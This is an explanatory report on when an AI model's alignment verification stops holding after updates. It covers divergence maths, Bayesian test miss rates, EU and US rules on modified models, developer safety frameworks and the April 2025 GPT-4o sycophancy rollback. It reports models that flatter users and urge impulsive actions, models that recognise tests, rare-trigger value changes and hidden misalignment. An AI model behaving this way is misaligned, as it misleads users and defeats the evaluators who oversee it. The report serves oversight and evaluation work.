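Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the verified version and the current one is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions. KL divergence does not obey this inequality, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that two models can each be within a tiny divergence of a third while the divergence between them is infinite.

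A less extreme example shows how this could mislead an evaluator. If the bad event starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and becomes 10% more likely with each of 50 updates, while nothing else changes, its probability ends at 1.17%.

| Measure | Largest single update | Sum over 50 updates | Verified version against final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.00005 | 0.0006 | 0.044 |
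| Log of worst-case ratio | 0.095 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

An evaluator who compared only neighbouring versions and added up the KL divergences would get 0.0006 nats and wrongly conclude that the rate was at most about 0.06%, when the true rate is almost 20 times higher. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so splitting a large change into small steps makes the sum much smaller than the divergence between the first and last versions.

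Evaluators can instead use Pinsker's inequality to convert each KL reading to a bound on total variation and add the bounds, but their sum soon becomes too large to be useful. At 0.02 nats per update, it reaches 100% after ten updates. Worst-case probability ratios multiply, so after ten updates with a ratio of 1.65 each, the probability of a behavior could have risen 150-fold.

Leakage bounds add up across updates, as total variation does. Usama and Qadir prove that the share of traffic that lies outside every declared region and gets a different decision than the original model would give is at most the sum of the leakage from each update. At 5% each, this bound reaches 100% after about 20 updates and guarantees nothing. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the auditor also has to allow less error for each successive update, from 3% for the first to 0.03% for the tenth. If earlier results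 influenced which update the developer released, each audit also needs fresh traffic or a further correction.

Comparing the current version directly with the verified one avoids these losses, which is a good reason to keep the verified weights and answers.

### The chance that a test missed the change

The mathematical limits describe the worst case consistent with the measurement. A Bayesian estimate instead gives the probability that the update changed the model's values and the evaluators missed it. Calculating it requires a prior probability that this kind of update changes values and the probability that the measurement would fail to detect such a change.

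Suppose evaluators think that 10% of similar updates change a model's values in a way that matters. Their test misses 20% of those changes and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless updates. Out of 1,000 such updates, 100 change the model's values, and 20 of those pass the test. Of the 900 harmless updates, 855 pass. So 20 of the 875 updates that pass, or 2.3%, have changed the model's values. If evaluators were 95% confident in the original verdict, they should be about 93% confident (0.95 × 0.977) that it still holds after an update that passes the test.

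If the test raises an alarm, the probability that the model's values have changed is 80/125, or 64%. That is a strong reason to investigate, but more than a third of alarms would be false.

A test's miss rate matters more than the size of the measured change. If a test missed 90% of changes in values, a pass would lower the probability of such a change only from 10% to 9.5%.

A second test helps only if it can detect what the first one misses. Passing two independent tests with the error rates above would lower the probability from 2.3% to 0.5%. But if neither test can detect 15% of value changes, because those changes appear only on a rare trigger, passing both would lower it only to 1.8%.

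A large reading should lower confidence in the verdict only if such readings are more common among updates that change the model's values than among harmless ones. Suppose a reading above some level occurs in 60% of updates that change values and 30% of harmless ones. Such a reading doubles the odds that the update changed values, so a prior probability of 10% rises to about 18%. If the reading is equally common in both groups, evaluators learn nothing from it about whether values changed, however large it is.

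The prior is hard to estimate because most published experiments used training data chosen to cause harm, so they don't show how often ordinary updates change a model's values. The miss rate is easier to estimate, because evaluators can induce drift of known strength and count how often their test detects it.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers face a similar problem when they replace the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They expect the new system to be better, but it has a much shorter record than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) work out how much of the old system's record can count as evidence that the new one is reliable in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

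Their method avoids specifying a full prior distribution, which few people could justify. The assessor supplies three numbers: a limit p on the old system's failure probability, the doubt a that the limit holds, and the confidence c that the new system is no worse than the old one. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. Before any testing, and provided c is greater than a, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

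1 − (c − a)(1 − p).

The table uses a limit of 0.1% and a doubt of 1%. Each entry is the highest expected failure probability after the new system has run a given number of tests with no failures.

| Clean tests of the new system | 90% confident it is no worse | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |

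The untested figures are high because a new system that is worse might fail every time. Ten tests are enough to make that very unlikely, so they lower the figures a lot. Further testing never brings the figure below 0.1%, because the assessor has claimed only that the old system was at least that good.

Littlewood and colleagues show that, once testing begins, it is optimistic to assume that the new system's failure rate has the same probability distribution as the old one's, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. An improvement might have turned frequent failures, which tests would catch, into rarer ones that they miss. In one of their examples, the expected failure probability after 100,000 tests without a failure could be 2.6 in 100,000, while reusing the old distribution gives 0.9 in 100,000.

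For an AI model, c should often be lower than for a software repair, because a programmer who fixes a bug is trying to make the system more reliable, whereas a company that fine-tunes a model on medical records is usually trying to improve its medical answers. The method also assumes that the tests represent real use. A model that recognises tests violates this assumption, and no number of clean results would fix that.

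### Updating a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In a *dynamic* safety case, confidence in each claim changes as new evidence arrives.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) built a method for updating confidence in software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. They divided confidence in the detector into 95.6% belief, 4.3% disbelief and 0.1% uncertainty, then added uncertainty because the test data might be poor. In simulated driving, a monitor checked whether the share of missed cones stayed below a threshold. Belief rose gradually while it did, but when the share crossed the threshold, some belief immediately moved to disbelief.

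This rule is deliberately not Bayesian. Simply adding one more miss to the counts would have lowered belief from 95.58% to 95.54%, so a long good record would have hidden a sudden deterioration. The same problem arises when an AI model is updated, because thousands of clean trials of the old version could outweigh a few failures of the new one. But the size of the penalty is a choice, so the result is a warning level rather than a probability of harm.

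The monitors can fail too, so *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) proposes a second set to check whether the first still works. For language models, that could mean periodically testing whether a monitor detects a planted change.

Alignment researchers have tended to leave such maintenance out of their safety cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and some critics have concluded that a safety case lets a developer stop testing after release. Other safety-critical industries continue evaluation after release. Doing the same for the largest AI models would be hard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles such as too much evidence, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically and a lack of common standards.

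### Smooth decline, half-life or cutoff

A smooth decline in confidence suits verdicts about averages. If a model refused 92% of a set of harmful requests when it was verified, and the total variation distance between its old and new responses to those requests is 0.03, it now refuses between 89% and 95% of them. This range widens in proportion to the change.

A *half-life* suits changes that evaluators can't see but that happen at a fairly steady rate, such as silent updates by a provider. Two monitoring studies by Chauvin and colleagues allow rough estimates. One found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in just over four months. At that rate, half of the endpoints would have changed after about 14 months. The other, more sensitive study found changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, a rate that would give a half-life of about three months. The half-life therefore depends heavily on how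 small a change is counted.

The essay *Version Drift* uses the term more loosely. It argues that an evaluation loses value when nobody can show that the current system matches the tested one, and that an evaluation of a fixed configuration can keep its value much longer than one of a chat service that changes often. This is right when the operator knows whether the model has changed. If the operator has the weights and a matching hash, time alone does not change the model, although users may start asking it different things. Once the operator knows that an update has occurred, the earlier estimate of its probability no longer matters.

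A *hard cutoff* suits claims about rare catastrophes and about values. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing that the rate has at most doubled requires a divergence so small that almost any training would exceed it. For values, confidence should drop as soon as the weights change, even if every measured change is zero, because the update itself carries a prior probability of changing values. In the Bayesian example, confidence fell from 95% to 93% after a clean test and would have fallen to 85.5% without one. Any further drop should depend more on the kind of training than on the distance.

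A cutoff can also be a boundary that someone has proved safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region of weights within which every model meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If an update falls outside the region, they move it back into it.

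## When the law treats a modified model as new

Regulators also need cutoffs, but few of theirs depend on how much a model's behaviour has changed. Most laws first determine which company is responsible for a modified model, and any duty to retest it follows from that. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, such as large language models, and *high-risk AI systems*, which are products that use AI for purposes such as hiring or medical care. A company that fine-tunes a language model to rank job applicants may have to check both sets of rules.

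### The one-third threshold

A general-purpose model's *provider* is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source releases. If a model is advanced enough to pose *systemic risk*, its provider must also evaluate it and reduce the risks. By default, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ *floating-point operations* (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

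The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run and including any later development by the provider or on the provider's behalf. The Commission chose this broad definition because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. A model therefore remains the same model in law however much its provider's further training changes its behaviour.

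Even so, the old verdict may no longer hold. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess the risks continuously, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. The lifecycle rule also means that updating a model doesn't bring forward its compliance deadline, which is 2 August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

If another company modifies the model, the guidelines lead through four steps.

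1. Establish who made the modification. This can be unclear when a customer fine-tunes through the provider's programming interface, and control over the weights may then be an important factor.
2. Decide whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Only then does the modifier become the provider of the modified model.
3. As an indication of a significant change, check whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.
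4. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, use a fixed threshold instead.

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Training compute known or possible to estimate | A third of that compute |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

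The fixed thresholds can be much stricter. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of that is 10²⁶, but a modifier who can't find out the figure has to use a threshold 30 times lower. The modifier can therefore take on legal duties because the developer kept its training compute secret.

The usual threshold is a ratio because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Training a larger model on the same new data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would cover small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones. For ordinary fine-tuning, the ratio is in effect the amount of new training text divided by the amount of old.

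A modifier who becomes a provider usually has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is classed the same way, and the modifier must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, and notify the Commission within two weeks.

The guidelines aren't binding on providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

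### Compute as a proxy for change

The guidelines give a formula for estimating the training compute of many language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B used 6,000 examples. At an assumed 300 tokens per example and two passes through the data, D is 3.6 million, and the compute is 6 × 8 billion × 3.6 million, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

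Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and a threshold of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The fine-tuning used less than a millionth of that, yet it made the model's answers on self-interest up to 31 points less aligned. To reach the threshold, Kaplan would have had to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens.

Even heavy retraining can fall short of the threshold. The mathematics model Llemma, one of the descendants of Llama 2 7B mentioned earlier, had 700 billion tokens of further training. Meta did the first 500 billion when it turned Llama 2 into Code Llama, and the present guidelines would count that as the original provider continuing its own model. An outside group of researchers added the other 200 billion. That was 8% of the 2.5 trillion tokens Meta had used by then, about a quarter of what the threshold requires.

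Compute also doesn't measure the direction of a change. Kaplan's copies trained on correct medical advice and on harmful advice used about the same amount of compute, so the threshold can't be used to distinguish them. Rewriting a system prompt, adding a tool or filling a memory uses no training compute. Compute is a worse measure of drift than weight distance, which at least depends on how the training changed the model.

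The compute threshold is meant to allocate duties predictably and with little effort, not to detect drift. A company can work out before training whether it will become a provider, without running any tests, and its estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30%. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A rule based on measured behaviour would require every small company that fine-tunes a model to run an evaluation to find out which rules applied to it.

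This is a good defence of the threshold as a way of deciding who fills in the documents, but it doesn't settle who should check a model after a small modification. The Commission justifies the modifier's duties partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should try to anticipate the effects of smaller ones. If anyone can download the model's weights, the provider would have to fine-tune copies in the cheap ways that others are likely to try, then test them.

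How strictly the threshold applies is also somewhat uncertain. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines, however, call the threshold indicative, require case-by-case assessment, and make the test a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A fine-tune that used little compute but stopped an advanced model from refusing requests about biological weapons could meet that test, yet a company that read only the FAQ would conclude that it had no need to check.

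### Carrying a verdict over to a similar model

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, describes the legal effect of such codes as limited, because following one creates no presumption of compliance.

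Appendix 2 of the Code's safety and security chapter has a rule for extending a verdict from one model to another. The developer applies it separately to each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, starting by choosing a *safe reference model*. This model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know enough about how the model works and have no other good reason to think its risk unacceptable.

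A second model counts as *similarly safe or safer* if it meets three conditions.

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the second model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on light-weight benchmarks relevant to the risk are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that could foreseeably increase the risk.

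The developer must allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. A model that qualifies doesn't need the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for that risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the test its own section in a sample safety framework that developers can adapt (METR, 2025).

The benchmark condition has an advantage over KL divergence and leakage because a model doesn't fail it by becoming less capable of harm. But it mainly limits capabilities. A copy of the reference model fine-tuned to stop refusing requests might retain the same virology knowledge and get the same scores. The third condition should catch that copy because the copy's tendencies have changed, but the condition covers only *known* differences. A developer who never compared the two models' refusals might not know of any. The rule is much stronger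 if the developer first runs a probe set on both models.

The Code gives no figure for the safety margin. Suppose both models answer half of 300 benchmark questions correctly. If the evaluators compare the two totals without matching the answers question by question, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8 to +8 percentage points, so the second model could be noticeably more capable despite the identical score.

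If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risk is unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or meet the full requirements for the second model. This gives the developer time to run new tests. But the verdict on the second model depends on the verdict on the first, so confidence in both should fall immediately.

Measure 7.6 of the Code covers updates to a single model. A developer must update the *model report*, which explains to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, when there are reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. The Code gives several examples:

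- A condition that the developer had listed in advance as undermining the justification has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, for example through further training or more computing power at the time of use.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
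- New findings suggest that the earlier evaluations were wrong, or much better methods have become available.

A developer that changes a model deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

These triggers fit the evidence on drift much better than the one-third threshold does. They cover new tools and uses, which don't change the weights, and the possibility that the original verdict was wrong. Their weakness is that the Code doesn't quantify "materially". A developer has to measure, or at least estimate, a change before deciding whether it is large enough to require a full assessment.

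### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must first undergo a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For many uses, including hiring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. A *substantial modification* makes the system legally new, so it needs another assessment.

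Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed, or does both. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the new provider.

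Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

| Change | How it bears on the definition |
|---|---|
| The employer also uses the tool for promotions, with attendance records and analysis of applicants' videos | Probably substantial, because the purpose, data and functions are all new |
| The employer uses it for every advertised job | The tool is the same but affects more people |
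| The employer retrains it on the past year's applications | The data is of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between groups |
| The employer changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cutoff | There is no new code or training data, but the risks may change |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Accuracy changes considerably, and the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

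Only the first case is fairly clear. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the subject. Schnurr suggested that they combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and don't count, and numerical thresholds where possible. The EU's draft guidance on cybersecurity for software offers a template, under which developers should consider whether an update creates new ways to attack a product, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks they had already identified.

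Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product rules, a company that substantially modifies a product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification left unaffected. This is sensible for a machine with separate parts, but for a language model someone would first have to show which aspects were unaffected, because even a narrow update can change decisions on other subjects.

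The definition also requires an assessed baseline, which a general-purpose chat system lacks because nobody assessed it for a particular purpose. If personnel staff gradually begin using a chat assistant to compare candidates, there may be no point at which anyone decides to change its purpose. Schnurr sees a harder problem with agents, which might take on a high-risk task by themselves while pursuing a broader goal.

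### What changed in 2026

The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council did not change the definition of substantial modification or the rules on when a modifier becomes a provider and when a system needs a new assessment. They postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

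They also spelled out what the original provider owes to a company that takes over its role by modifying a system. Where relevant, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. Failure to cooperate can lead to a fine. This duty could matter a lot, because a company can't measure how far a system has changed since it was verified without information about the verified version. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

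High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Under the original Act, a significant change is essentially the same as a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change. The exemption gives companies a reason to release a system before the deadline and then avoid redesigning it, even if the redesign would make it safer.

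### Changes approved in advance

A system that keeps learning in use would need constant reassessment if every change counted as a substantial modification. The AI Act therefore excludes changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation. For other systems, the general definition similarly excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

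Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A broad first assessment costs more but leaves room for later updates, while a narrow one postpones the work. This resembles the choice between verifying a permitted range of model configurations and verifying a single one.

The United States has a more developed version for medical devices. Under a December 2022 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for software that uses AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan have three parts.

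1. A *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
3. An *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Suppose a device detects tumours in scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner. The manufacturer could then release the updated version only if it missed no more tumours than the approved one on a set of images reserved for testing. A change outside the plan would need a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

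Such a plan commits the developer to the permitted change in advance, as declaring an envelope before training does. The FDA's approach works best for a device with one narrow task, because the manufacturer can list the ways it might fail. A plan for a general-purpose chat model would also need criteria for the many dispositions that the update should not change.

The 2022 law also guards against gradual drift. Manufacturers bring many new devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared or approved before those changes, so a series of small updates can't move the standard for the next device. The EU's definition of substantial modification has no equivalent safeguard. Schnurr, writing in a series supported by companies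 including Apple and Microsoft, argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the definition, but suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification.

Approving changes to each AI system in advance can still miss a change in how the systems work together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system within an approved plan, and its scores for elderly patients become more accurate. The second system, which its vendor validated on the old scores, may now perform worse although nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, so the hospital would need to test the two systems together.

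### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning. A company that uses little compute to fine-tune somebody else's model is outside the law, however much the model's behaviour changes, because the law covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute.

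California's law requires covered developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. Unlike the EU's test, California's test for a developer's own updates is whether the version has changed enough, which is closer to the question an evaluator would ask.

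But SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. This lets developers use better measures than compute as the science improves, but it also lets them choose a measure that rarely triggers a report. Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can criticise a weak rule. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, but following a weak rule doesn't count as breaking it.

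New York's RAISE Act, in the form the legislature passed in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million, even when the new model was far below the 10²⁶ threshold. The reason was that a distilled model could inherit dangerous abilities at a small fraction of the original cost. The EU guidelines, by contrast, let a company leave out the compute used to train the parent model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

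## Choosing the trigger for a new verification

The law leaves much to developers' judgement, so developers set the triggers for most retesting in their own safety frameworks. These public documents describe how a developer tests for severe risks and responds to them. Nine of the policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* specify how often the developer will evaluate its models.

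### From fixed multiples to judgement

In 2023 and 2024 the leading developers used numerical triggers, mostly based on *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Their current documents rely mainly on judgement and time intervals. These documents are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind.

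| Developer | Early trigger | Trigger in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than twice the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Reasonable grounds to think the risks are no longer acceptable; a check every six months |
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | A risk report every three to six months; a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model |
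| Google DeepMind | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | New capabilities or better performance that could undermine the case for release |

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and that improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the risks acceptable. After each round of post-training, Google compares the new version's origin, size, input types and general benchmark scores with those of the last version it fully assessed. It may also run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

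This rule could miss a model that became less honest without becoming more capable. When Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned small models on harmless questions, compliance with harmful requests sometimes doubled, but scores on a knowledge test did not change consistently. Those models could therefore have passed a comparison of general benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar gap. OpenAI presumes that fine-tuned, distilled or quantized versions of a model below the threshold for high capability need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. That is reasonable for judging whether a model knows enough to help build a weapon, but it is little help in judging whether the model has kept its dispositions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting this framework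 in August 2026.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has broader triggers, including riskier uses of a model and serious incidents. It also provides for lighter tests when OpenAI releases an updated model. At the six-monthly check, OpenAI can leave its report unchanged if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model passes the EU Code of Practice's test for being similarly safe or safer.

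Some triggers don't require a measured change. One threshold in Anthropic's policy applies if the company observes AI-driven research doubling the pace of AI progress, or expects it to. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the system card for its newest released model had said that the model probably did not meet it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Triggers like these suit changes in values, because the kind of training a model receives can be a better warning than how much the model has changed.

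### Carrying an assessment over from an earlier model

Developers also argue that evidence about one model applies to another. Anthropic's policy allows it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Its inference from Mythos 5 to Fable 5 had a strong justification because the underlying model was the same. The UK AI Security Institute's result for a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 can be applied to the released model only if nothing relevant changed between the two. Running the same probe set on both would test that directly.

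Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a looser kind of carry-over argument. It concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally, and gives four reasons:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
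- The processes that produced these particular models are somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The alignment assessment of the models themselves suggests that it is unlikely.

Four reasons can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they don't share a weakness. If earlier models could hide misalignment from Anthropic's tests, the first and last reasons might both fail. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

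METR reviewed the report in November 2026 and said it understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Faster progress makes each new model less like the earlier ones, which weakens the first reason.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved an update that the company expected to be subtle. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

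The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
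|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | Ratings and preferences of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

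No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers had no explicit instruction to look for it either. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but its scores were good, and OpenAI decided to release it.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

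The A/B test was weak evidence because it partly measured what the update had trained the model to produce. A model rewarded for thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for users. Testing each change separately also couldn't show how the changes would interact. A measure of overall difference would probably not have helped, since every major update changes many answers. Asking both versions questions designed to elicit flattery would have had a much better chance of catching the problem, since it was obvious within two days of use.

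Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone. It also planned an optional early trial for users and promised to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. By December 2026 its approach to measuring alignment also included adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026).

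### When a new test is worth its cost

A new verification is worth paying for when

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the old verdict no longer holds, H is the harm from relying on it anyway, and C is the cost of testing, including any delay to the release. If testing would catch only a share d of the failures, the left side becomes p × d × H.

In the GPT-4o case, harm of one cent per weekly user would have totaled $5 million. A reliable sycophancy test costing $50,000 would then have been worth running if the chance of a problem was above 1%.

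Running cheap tests first can reduce the number of expensive ones. Suppose, as in the earlier Bayesian example, that 10% of updates change a model's values in a way that matters. A set of probes misses 20% of those changes and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless updates. The probes cost $1,000. Full verification costs $50,000 and catches 90% of the changes it is used on. The table gives the average cost per update, including the harm from changes that nobody catches.

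| Harm if the verdict is wrong | No testing | Probes, then full verification after an alarm | Full verification every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,050 | $51,000 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $35,250 | $60,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $287,250 | $150,000 |

The figure of $35,250 has three parts. The probes cost $1,000. They raise an alarm for 12.5% of updates, which adds an average of $6,250 for full verification. The tests miss harmful changes in 2.8% of updates, which adds an average of $28,000. Under these assumptions, starting with probes is the cheapest policy when the potential harm is between about $100,000 and $2.4 million.

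The risk also builds up over successive updates. An update that passes the probes still has a 2.3% chance of having changed the model's values, so the combined chance is 4.5% after two such updates and 6.7% after three. With $1 million at stake, full verification is worthwhile once p exceeds 5.6%, so the third update should trigger it even if all three passed the probes. This accumulated risk is a better reason for a periodic check than the passage of time alone.

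For catastrophic harm, the rule calls for full verification after almost every update. If H is $10 billion and full verification costs $1 million, verifying is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.01%. No cheap test described so far could lower p from a prior of 10% to that threshold. In such cases, evaluators can use measured change to decide what to test first, but not to justify skipping full verification.

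The calculation also depends on who pays for the harm. If a developer expects to bear only a tenth of the $1 million, its own threshold for full verification rises from 5.6% to 56%. This is the main argument for letting regulators or customers set the trigger. Continuous checking can be expensive too. OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

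### A tiered procedure for one update

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an open-weight model to answer customers' questions. It has trained a new LoRA adapter on 5,000 questions about medicines and wants to know whether the verdict from the last alignment verification still applies. A wrong verdict could cost about $1 million. The evaluators set these rules before they see any results.

| Tier | Keep the old verdict | Go further | Block the release |
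|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Everything matches the verified version | Only declared changes | Any undeclared change, until someone explains it |
| Behavioural probes | Every change is within 5 points, and this is at most the second update since full verification | Any interval extends beyond a 5-point loss | A dangerous answer that the verified version never gave |
| Internal diffing | Never | No worrying lead, or one that new probes don't confirm | New probes confirm a harmful change |
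| Full verification | Never; a pass produces a new verdict | Results too uncertain to decide | Failure of any required test |

To check what has changed, the evaluators compare hashes of the base weights, adapter, system prompt, tools and settings with those they stored at the last verification. Only the adapter has changed, as the company declared, so they continue.

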